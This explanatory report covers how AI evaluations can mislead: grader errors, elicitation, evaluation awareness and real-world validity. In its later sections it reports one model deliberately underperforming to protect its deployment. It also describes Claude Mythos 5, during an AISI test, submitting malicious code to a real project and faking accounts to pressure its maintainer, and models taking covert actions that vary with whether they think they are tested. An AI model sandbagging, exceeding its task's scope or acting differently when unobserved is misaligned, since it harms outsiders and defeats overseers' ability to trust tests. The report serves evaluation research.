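A pilot is the best time to find such problems. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing scientific research, followed the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. It reports that trial runs exposed shortcuts, which the designers then closed. They also had a separate agent do the final scoring on test data that the agent under test could not reach.

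### What the logs reveal

An agent can pass a task by finding the answer online, or fail it because a tool was broken. The score doesn't show this, so an evaluator has to read the logs to find out. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI, the evaluator METR and several other organisations wrote a joint guide to this work, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

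Their example begins with an unexpectedly low score on 40 security puzzles. They first stated their purpose, which was to find out whether they could trust the evaluation. They put the logs into a database, read some of them, and noticed that agents sometimes refused to continue because a step seemed too dangerous, so they narrowed the question to refusals. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they wrote a scanner, in this case a language model instructed to sort each log into one of four categories of refusal. They then checked the scanner against human labels. The last step is a statistical analysis of the results.

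Nobody can read every log of a large test, so Dubois and colleagues suggest looking first at successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that came close to a time or length limit, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. CAISI recommends starting with a scanner that flags too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases it misses. CAISI's scanners also became more reliable when given each task's intended solution.

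A scanner can make mistakes too, so it needs the same checks as any other grader. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is often more informative than doing more runs. Their argument is convincing for broken tools and missing files, but less so for subtle behaviour, since Dubois and colleagues report that scanners detect explicit signs of cheating better than implicit ones.

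### How far graders agree

Even human graders disagree. One careful person may be enough to grade a factual question, but for qualities such as tone or harmfulness, Dubois and colleagues recommend several people, who ideally should not know how the AI grader marked the same answers.

The percentage of answers on which two graders agree can make their agreement look better than it is when most answers are correct. Suppose two benefits specialists grade the same 100 answers, each marks 92 correct, and they give the same mark to 94. If each had marked 92% correct at random, they would have agreed on about 85.3 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here it is (94 − 85.3) / (100 − 85.3), or about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The specialists should discuss the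 six answers they disagree on and clarify the marking rules before anyone uses their marks to check a machine.

AI graders can do much worse on matters of taste. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between language models. Human preferences are noisy, so two people would also have disagreed on some of them.

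Other errors are systematic. Dubois and colleagues note that AI graders can favour longer answers, and sometimes their own answers or those of similar models. When a grader compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. The size of these biases varies between datasets, so evaluators have to measure them on their own data, and again whenever they change the grading model. If the agency's assistant and grader come from the same model family, the grader may score the assistant's mistakes too leniently.

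A grader that marks answers right or wrong has a sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and a specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose the agency's grader has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%. It would agree with a perfect specialist on about 94% of the assistant's answers but would still accept two in five of the wrong ones.

### Correcting the score for the grader's errors

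A grader accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the benefits assistant, this is (0.92 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.58, or 89.7%. About 359 of the 400 answers are correct and 41 are wrong. The grader accepts 352 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones, for a total of 368, or 92%. An accuracy of 89.7% is a fail under the agency's rule, but the grader's leniency raised the score to 92%, which is inconclusive.

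The check in the agency's plan might not reveal this. Specialists are to regrade 100 random answers, and all 400 if they disagree with the grader on more than five. With this grader, they would disagree on about six on average, and would go on to regrade all 400 only 54% of the time. The grader handles wrong answers badly, but 100 random answers include only about ten of them.

Ten wrong answers are also too few to correct the score precisely. If the grader rejects six of them, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 31% to 83%. The corrected accuracy could be from 80% to 93%, even before the agency allows for the other sources of uncertainty. With 100 wrong answers, of which the grader rejects 60, the range narrows to 88% to 91%. The agency could collect more wrong answers from earlier versions of the assistant, if their mistakes resemble those of the current version.

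*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected score and a method for deciding how many correct and how many wrong answers people should label. The correction always adds some uncertainty. Here it divides by 0.58, so the standard error of 1.36 points for independent answers grows to about 2.3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. At zero, the grader accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, so no formula can recover the true rate.

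The correction also assumes that the two rates are the same for all the answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The grader's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97% on 164 pairs with known labels, and these rates were then applied to 65,704 pairs. With such a grader, a true rate of 5% would appear as about 7.4%, so the correction can matter a lot for rare events even when the grader is good. But if the 164 pairs were easier to judge than the rest, the corrected figure would still be wrong. The agency faces the same risk if a new version of the assistant makes more plausible mistakes.

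### Combining machine marks with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption by measuring the machine grader's error on the test itself. People mark a random sample of the answers, and the machine marks all of them. In the simplest version, the evaluator takes the machine's average mark on the answers people didn't mark, then adds the average of the human mark minus the machine mark on the answers they did.

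Suppose the agency's grader accepts 92% of the 300 answers that specialists don't regrade. Among the 100 that they do, the grader accepts 92 and the specialists accept 90. The estimate is 92% − 2% = 90%. If the grader is too lenient, it is equally lenient, on average, in both groups, so the leniency cancels out. The general form, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), includes a weight λ:

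estimate = λ × (average machine mark on the other answers) + average of (human mark − λ × machine mark) on the human-marked answers.

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the machine's marks. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is correct on average even if the machine is biased. The choice affects only the precision, and a good choice gives more weight to the machine's marks when they closely follow the human ones.

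The benefit depends heavily on the grader. With the agency's lenient grader, the best λ and independent answers, 100 human marks plus 300 machine marks are worth about as much as 147 human marks alone. An unlimited supply of machine marks would raise this only to about 174. If the grader rejected 95% of wrong answers instead of 60%, the equivalent would be about 241 human marks with 300 machine marks and about 456 with an unlimited supply. Improving the grader would therefore help the agency more than using it to mark more answers.

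Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that adding marks from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations on a test of search results reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human annotations alone would give. In a live system, 100 human labels, which took two hours of expert time, were enough to identify the best of three versions, and a later experiment with customers confirmed the choice.

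*Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that the method sometimes did worse than human labels alone when there were very few of them, and it proposed modifications for that case. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, so an evaluator can set that number in the test plan. The agency also needs new human labels for each version of the assistant, because the method measures the grader's errors on one set of answers.

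### Checks that every plan can afford

Most of the faults above leave traces that a small team can find in a few days.

| Check | What the agency does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | Has a third specialist answer 50 questions in their own words, and puts the answers through the harness and grader | A faulty key, broken software or an overly strict grader, if many of the answers fail |
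| Worthless answers | Submits blank replies, and "you are entitled" for every question | A lenient grader, or questions that are easy to guess |
| Key check | Re-examines 20 questions marked right and 20 marked wrong | Wrong keys, in either direction |
| Grader check | Regrades 100 random answers, plus as many known wrong answers as it can collect | Low sensitivity or specificity |
| Log reading | Reads 30 logs in full, including the shortest and longest | Missing files, failed searches and shortcuts |
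| Leak check | Lists everyone who has seen the questions, including suppliers | Possible contamination |

The first two checks take the least work because they need no new judgements about the assistant's answers. Submitting blank replies would have exposed the fault in τ-bench within minutes. If 70% of claimants in the test are entitled to the benefit they ask about, an assistant that always says yes will score about 70%, and the agency should report that figure next to the 92%.

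Having five or six experts review every question, as OpenAI did, makes sense for a benchmark that developers around the world use, but few agencies could justify it for 400 questions. Scanning every log with an AI model is probably unnecessary for an assistant that only answers questions, but worthwhile for an agent that can search the web or change records.

The agency can try out all of these checks on its 20 tuning files, and make any repairs, before it registers the plan.

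## Did the test draw out what the model can and would do?

Even with a correct answer key and a fair grader, a score shows only what a model did under the conditions of the test. That may be enough for the benefits assistant, because the agency tests it with the settings that claimants will get. It is often not enough for dangerous abilities, where developers and regulators hope for a low score. If a model does badly on a test of breaking into computer networks, there are at least four possible explanations:

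- It lacks the ability.
- The evaluator gave it confusing instructions, poor tools or too little time.
- It refused because of its safety training.
- It recognised the test and held back.

How much a low score should reassure anyone depends on how often the test misses an ability that the model has. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and u the probability that a model with the ability fails the test anyway. If models without the ability always fail, the probability that a model has the ability despite failing is

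q × u / (q × u + 1 − q).

If q is 30% and u is 50%, the result is about 18%. If better testing cuts u to 10%, it falls to about 4%. Adding questions does not help much if they all come with the same poor instructions.

Whether a refusal is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would misbehave. Refusing to attack a network is a good result in an alignment evaluation, but in a capability evaluation it prevents the evaluator from measuring whether the model can carry out the attack.

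### Elicitation, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats elicitation, the search for conditions under which a model shows what it can do, as a series of experiments. A procedure based on its guide could run as follows:

1. Decide which level of performance the claim is about. For a dangerous ability, this is usually the best result a capable attacker could get. For a public service, it is what ordinary users get.
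2. Divide the items into three sets with no overlap: a handful for exploration, most of the rest for tuning, and the remainder for the final score.
3. Work through the exploratory items by hand and compare the results with the developer's published scores. A large shortfall may mean that a provider is running a degraded version of the model, for example one that can take in less text.
4. On the tuning items, try clearer instructions, other answer formats, better tools and more reasoning effort. A person or a language model can write the variants.
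5. Choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on, and record any attempts to get round them.
6. Raise the budget of time or computing until further increases stop helping.
7. Fix the settings and run the final items.

The evaluator should record every setting tried, including the discarded ones. The Network calls tuning settings on the final test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, because it overfits the settings to those items and makes the score too high.

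Chance alone can produce this error. Suppose the benefits agency tried 20 wordings of the instructions on its 400 test questions, and that with every wording the assistant had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. The best of the 20 would score nearly 93% on average, and there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one wording reached 371 correct answers, the pass mark for independent questions. On new questions, that best wording's expected score would still be 90%.

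Overfitting makes a model look more capable than it is, while weak elicitation makes it look less capable. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to tune hard for the benchmarks they advertise, but much less reason to do so for tests of dangerous abilities. This is presumably one reason the EU's Code of Practice requires strong elicitation.

### How much the model may spend

An agent that runs out of budget when it has nearly finished a task scores zero, the same as an agent that could not start it. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens. AISI found that models succeed more often at computer-security tasks when they have larger budgets, and the International Network refers evaluators to this work.

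A score at a single budget can therefore be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. Testing several budgets and reporting the score at each is more informative. If an agent solved 20% of the tasks with a million tokens, 30% with ten million and 40% with a hundred million, an attacker who spent more might well solve more than 40%. If the score had been 40% at all three budgets, the evaluator would have some reason to think that the budget was not limiting the agent.

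Even with a generous budget, a test cannot find the upper limit of a model's abilities if the tasks are too easy. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find that limit quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set a limit without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

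### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses results for the previous model to explain how the setups differ. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one step to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and shortens long conversations by replacing earlier text with a summary (compaction).

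| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An evaluator who tried only low effort on the standard setup would have reported 17.5% for a model that can solve almost all of the games. On that setup, the run without reasoning also cost more than the run at maximum effort, about $50,000 compared with about $26,000. Choosing the 99.9% result after seeing all six slightly overstates the model's ability, but the other five are so close that this hardly matters here.

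ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted setup to find out how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Astra's 100% came from the adapted setup, so comparing it with Fable's 79% means comparing two setups as well as two models.

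According to the International Network, evaluators who compare models should always score the answers in the same way, but whether the models should also get the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Equal settings make sense for a company choosing a model for software it has already built. To find out whether any of several models could help an attacker, the evaluator should test each at its best, since an attacker would not stay with a prompt that works badly. Equal settings are also less neutral if someone developed them on one of the models. Evaluators who tune each model separately can at least spend the same effort on each. ARC Prize now reports both setups, clearly labelled, and this seems the best practice whenever an evaluator has the resources.

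### How evaluators detect awareness

Good elicitation assumes the model is trying. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use, which would make the test less representative of that use.

The easiest way to detect such evaluation awareness is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but this finds only voiced awareness. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. It found unvoiced awareness in 6.5% of cases and voiced awareness in 0.8%, according to *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) by Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI models for deception.

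The most recent figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's system card and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43% doesn't show whether the model would have behaved much worse, slightly worse or even better without that awareness.

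Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how awareness of being tested affects behaviour by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and counting how often it then took covert actions. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So awareness made o3 behave better, but did not account for all of its good behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research suggests that the model may weigh several considerations at once, or that some hidden awareness may remain after the visible passages are deleted.

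### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo Research's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, in which the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and underperformed to protect its own deployment. Apollo had earlier seen some models from 2024 underperform strategically. These cases show that sandbagging happens, but not how often it happens in current models.

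Crude sandbagging can be detected statistically. A model that knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, and would get 10 or fewer right less than one time in a thousand. A score that low therefore suggests that the model knew many of the answers and avoided them. Moderate underperformance cannot be detected this way. Evaluators with fine-tuning access can also train the model briefly on correct solutions. If its score then jumps, the model probably had the ability already.

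In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It treats "diffuse sandbagging", presumably underperformance spread thinly over many tasks, as a separate risk. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

### Replaying the July incident

AISI published the most detailed study of how a model's awareness of being tested complicates a safety test after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual security safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious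 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident without internet access to find out how much this belief mattered. The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying realistic replies, or asked it about the maintainer.

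With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Anyone who had tested the model only by asking questions would have wrongly predicted its behavior. Five of the other six models compared also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

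The researchers also built 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
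| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of 0% warrants less confidence than the other 0%. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

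The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the newer models' restraint to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

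Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. A model has a reason to behave well if it believes its morals are being tested, but it may see no harm in attacking targets it believes are fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' replies were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Models can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was in July, and so can evaluators. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI has also found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use, models reasoned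 that they were in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Evaluators have three main ways of dealing with awareness, and each has limits.

Testers can make the test more realistic. The benefits agency can do this easily by sending real questions through the same channel that claimants use. It is much harder when the test needs a convincing copy of the internet, as the results for GPT-6 Astra show. Connecting the test to the real internet would solve that problem, but such a connection also allowed the July incident to affect outsiders.

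Evaluators can examine or alter the model's internal states. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to use this method. Apollo Research wants them to have the same tools, along with the model's full reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards. The alteration might also change other things about the model, so an increase in bad behaviour may not come only from the loss of awareness.

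The easiest option is to report how often the model says it is being tested, and the International Network recommends including this alongside the results. But a model can be aware of a test without writing that down, so a low rate is only weak evidence that it was unaware. Asking the model afterwards finds more cases, as it did with Mythos 5, though the question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have during the task.

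### Can the effect be bounded?

Apollo Research is more pessimistic about what behavioural tests can still establish. It argues that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and act differently once deployed, and that more capable models will probably conceal their awareness better. Evaluators without access to a model's internals should therefore assume that awareness is always present and always affects the results.

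On the other view, awareness of being tested is a source of error that evaluators can measure. The goal proposed by cheema is "evaluation invariance", where a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Tests could then still have value even if the model recognized every one. The experiment on o3 supports this view to some extent, since removing the visible awareness less than doubled the rate of covert actions. But the experiment covers only one older model, and any remaining hidden awareness would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

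A simple calculation shows what it would take to bound the effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of all test runs and is aware of the test in a share a of them. Even if it never misbehaves when aware, its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining runs can be no higher than

r / (1 − a).

If the model was aware of being tested in 43% of runs, the misbehaviour rate in the unaware runs is at most about 1.8 times the overall rate. If it was aware in 90%, the rate in the unaware runs could be ten times the overall rate. Awareness also weakens the evidence from a test that finds no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without misbehaviour would put the rate below about 1%, but if the model was aware in 43% of them, only the other 171 count and the limit rises to about 1.8%. If it was aware in 95%, only 15 count and the limit is about 18%.

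The bound depends on the evaluator having counted unvoiced as well as voiced awareness, and on the model having had similar opportunities to misbehave in the aware and unaware runs. The second assumption is harder to defend, because a scenario that offers an obvious chance to do serious harm probably also makes a model suspicious, so the unaware runs may mostly be ones that offered little chance to do harm. Evaluators can check this by comparing the two groups of scenarios, or avoid the problem by changing the model's awareness within the same scenario, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did. If awareness is always present, as Apollo Research advises evaluators to assume, a equals 1 and the calculation gives no bound.

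## Do test results hold in real use?

A test score can be accurate and still poorly predict how a system performs after launch. Once the benefits assistant is in service, claimants may ask different questions from those in the test, the assistant may run in a different configuration, and a person has to describe the problem and act on the answer. All of these affect the test's external validity.

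### Different questions

Suppose the assistant answers 97% of simple questions correctly and 72% of complex ones. Simple questions make up 80% of the test, so the score is

0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 72% = 92%.

The agency drew those questions from its advisers' records. It then puts the assistant on a telephone line, where 60% of the questions are complex, because people with simple ones have already found the answer on the website. The assistant is as good as before at both kinds of question, but its accuracy on the line is

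0.40 × 97% + 0.60 × 72% = 82%.

This is called case-mix shift. Each additional percentage point of complex questions lowers accuracy by 0.25 percentage points, so the assistant meets the 90% requirement only if no more than 28% of questions are complex.

The agency can correct for the shift without rerunning the test by scoring each type of question separately and weighting the scores by each type's share of real use. Each complex answer then counts three times as much as before, and each simple answer half as much. The agency needs to know the real mix of questions, but finding out takes little work because staff can sort calls by type without writing an answer key. A random sample of 200 calls would estimate the share of complex questions to within about seven percentage points, and an error of that size would change the estimated accuracy by less than two points.

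Reweighting makes the score less precise because most of the result now depends on the test's only 80 complex questions. Even if all the answers were independent, the standard error would rise from 1.4 to 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from 76% to 88%. An agency that expects mostly complex questions should put more of them in the test. With 320 complex and 80 simple questions, the standard error would be 1.7 points.

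The correction also assumes that the assistant answers callers' complex questions as accurately as the complex questions in the test. This could easily be wrong, since callers' questions may be harder in ways that the label "complex" does not capture. If the assistant answered only 60% of callers' complex questions correctly, its overall accuracy on the line would be 75%, but the reweighted score would still be 82%.

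Reweighting also cannot help with a type of question that the test left out. If a tenth of calls concern a new benefit, and the assistant answers 82% of the others correctly, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 84%.

Narrower categories make the questions within each one more alike, but leave fewer test questions in each. Ten benefits, two levels of difficulty and two languages would make 40 groups, with an average of ten test questions each. The agency should therefore choose the few characteristics that affect accuracy most. Language may be one of them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) covers gaps between languages in its evaluation of AI answers to election questions.

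### A different configuration

Companies often offer the same model in a consumer app and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to the model. Evaluators like APIs because a program can submit thousands of questions. But the app may add instructions, web search or safeguards that the API lacks, so its answers can differ from those collected through the API.

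Whether test results hold in real use became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), tested seven chatbots on voters' questions. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the results for the American broadcaster NPR, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the story. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

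Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

IFPG's follow-up was the right kind of check because it changed the configuration and kept the chatbot the same, but how conclusive it is depends on the number of questions. If an evaluator put 50 questions through both routes and only one route gave the right answer on ten of them, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 12 points either way. The web version could then be noticeably better without the evaluator detecting it. With 500 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would extend about four points either way.

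Companies made the same objection in 2024, after journalists and academics had experts rate more than 130 answers that five models gave through APIs. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a second test of four consumer chatbots, using six of the same questions. Meta AI and Google's Gemini now gave stock replies that were uninformative but not inaccurate. ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions better than their API versions had. For example, both correctly indicated that Texas restricts campaign clothing at polling places, which the API versions had got wrong. But neither directed users to the voting website that its developer had promised to recommend.

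The 2024 comparison probably overstates the effect of the configuration. Proof News repeated only questions that had produced inaccurate answers in the first round. Since a model's answers vary between attempts, some of those questions would have gotten better answers the second time even through the API. The companies could also have updated their models in the weeks between rounds. A fair comparison would run a new random sample of questions through both routes on the same day.

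The benefits agency's plan keeps the model, instructions and settings fixed, but moving the assistant to a telephone line adds speech recognition. If speech recognition garbled an important fact in one call in 20, and the assistant answered all of those calls wrongly, accuracy would fall from 82% to 78%. Staff could check for this in an afternoon by reading 50 test questions aloud over the line.

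### People in the conversation

NPR also ran its own test, with reporters posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots declined to recommend candidates when first asked, so a test with only one question would have recorded five refusals. The reporters got around most of the refusals by saying they were in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter.

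OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to elicit a particular response and that few voters use ChatGPT in this way. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of its US conversations in one week of September. These are good objections to claims about how often chatbots recommend candidates, but NPR's test still shows that ordinary persistence can get past the refusals. Evaluators have to sample real conversations to measure how often this happens.

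People using a model can also do worse than the model does alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford and elsewhere describe a trial with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models or any source they liked.

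When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% on average. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out relevant details and did not always pick out the correct suggestion from the model's reply. The models date from 2024, and users might get better questions from a newer one. But more medical knowledge could not have helped much, because the models already had almost all they needed.

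The benefits assistant could lose accuracy in the same way. Its test supplies a complete case file, but a real claimant's file may not show that a partner moved in last week. Suppose 85% of claimants mention every relevant fact, the assistant answers 92% of those claimants correctly, and 90% of those who get a correct answer understand and act on it. Then about 70% of all claimants (0.85 × 0.92 × 0.90) end up doing the right thing. A perfectly accurate assistant would raise this to about 77%, while getting every claimant to mention the relevant facts would raise it to about 83%. The agency would therefore gain more from asking a short list of questions at the start of each call than from using a better model.

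A similar loss can occur between a person's work and its final result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Releases may have risen less than coding activity because writing code is only part of producing software. If coding took 35% of the work on each release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 29%. An accurate evaluation of coding speed could therefore mislead a company that wanted to know how many more products it could ship.

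### NIST's pilot with three kinds of testing

NIST's ARIA programme tests each application with fixed prompts, with attackers and with ordinary users. Its pilot (NIST, 2025, report AI 700-2) used three harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious ones. An application that discusses television series without revealing the plot stood in for one that must protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner represented the risks of personalisation, and a travel planner represented the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods.

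Each application's guardrails specified what it must withhold and what it must provide, so an application that refused every request would fail. For model testing, NIST wrote 16 prompts across the three tasks. Red teamers tried to break the guardrails. Field testers chatted with an application until they felt they had the information they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations.

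NIST combined the results in a measurement tree. The lowest level contains answers to individual questions, such as whether an application broke a guardrail. These answers feed into one score for the annotators' labels and another for users' perceptions, then into a score for each kind of testing, and finally into a single score for validity and reliability. The maximum score is 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

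| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each did a different task. Comparing each application's own results across the types of testing is more informative. If evaluators had used only fixed prompts, Application A would have looked almost free of risk, and Application C would have looked much worse than it did in field testing. So an evaluator could not have predicted the field results by adding the same amount to every model-testing score.

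Field testing also found a problem that a search for leaks would miss. The questionnaire scores indicate that Application B revealed no spoilers, but its information received only middling scores for being helpful, complete and satisfying, perhaps because the application withheld too much.

The conclusion depends on how the tree combines its branches. The published figures fit a rule that uses the highest of the three testing scores as the overall score. They also fit an average for the annotators' labels but a median for users' perceptions in field testing. If users' perceptions were averaged too, Application B's field testing score would fall from 4.29 to about 3.46. Its overall score would then be 3.55, and the greatest concern would be red teaming instead of field testing. Readers can at least see such choices in the tree and try a different rule.

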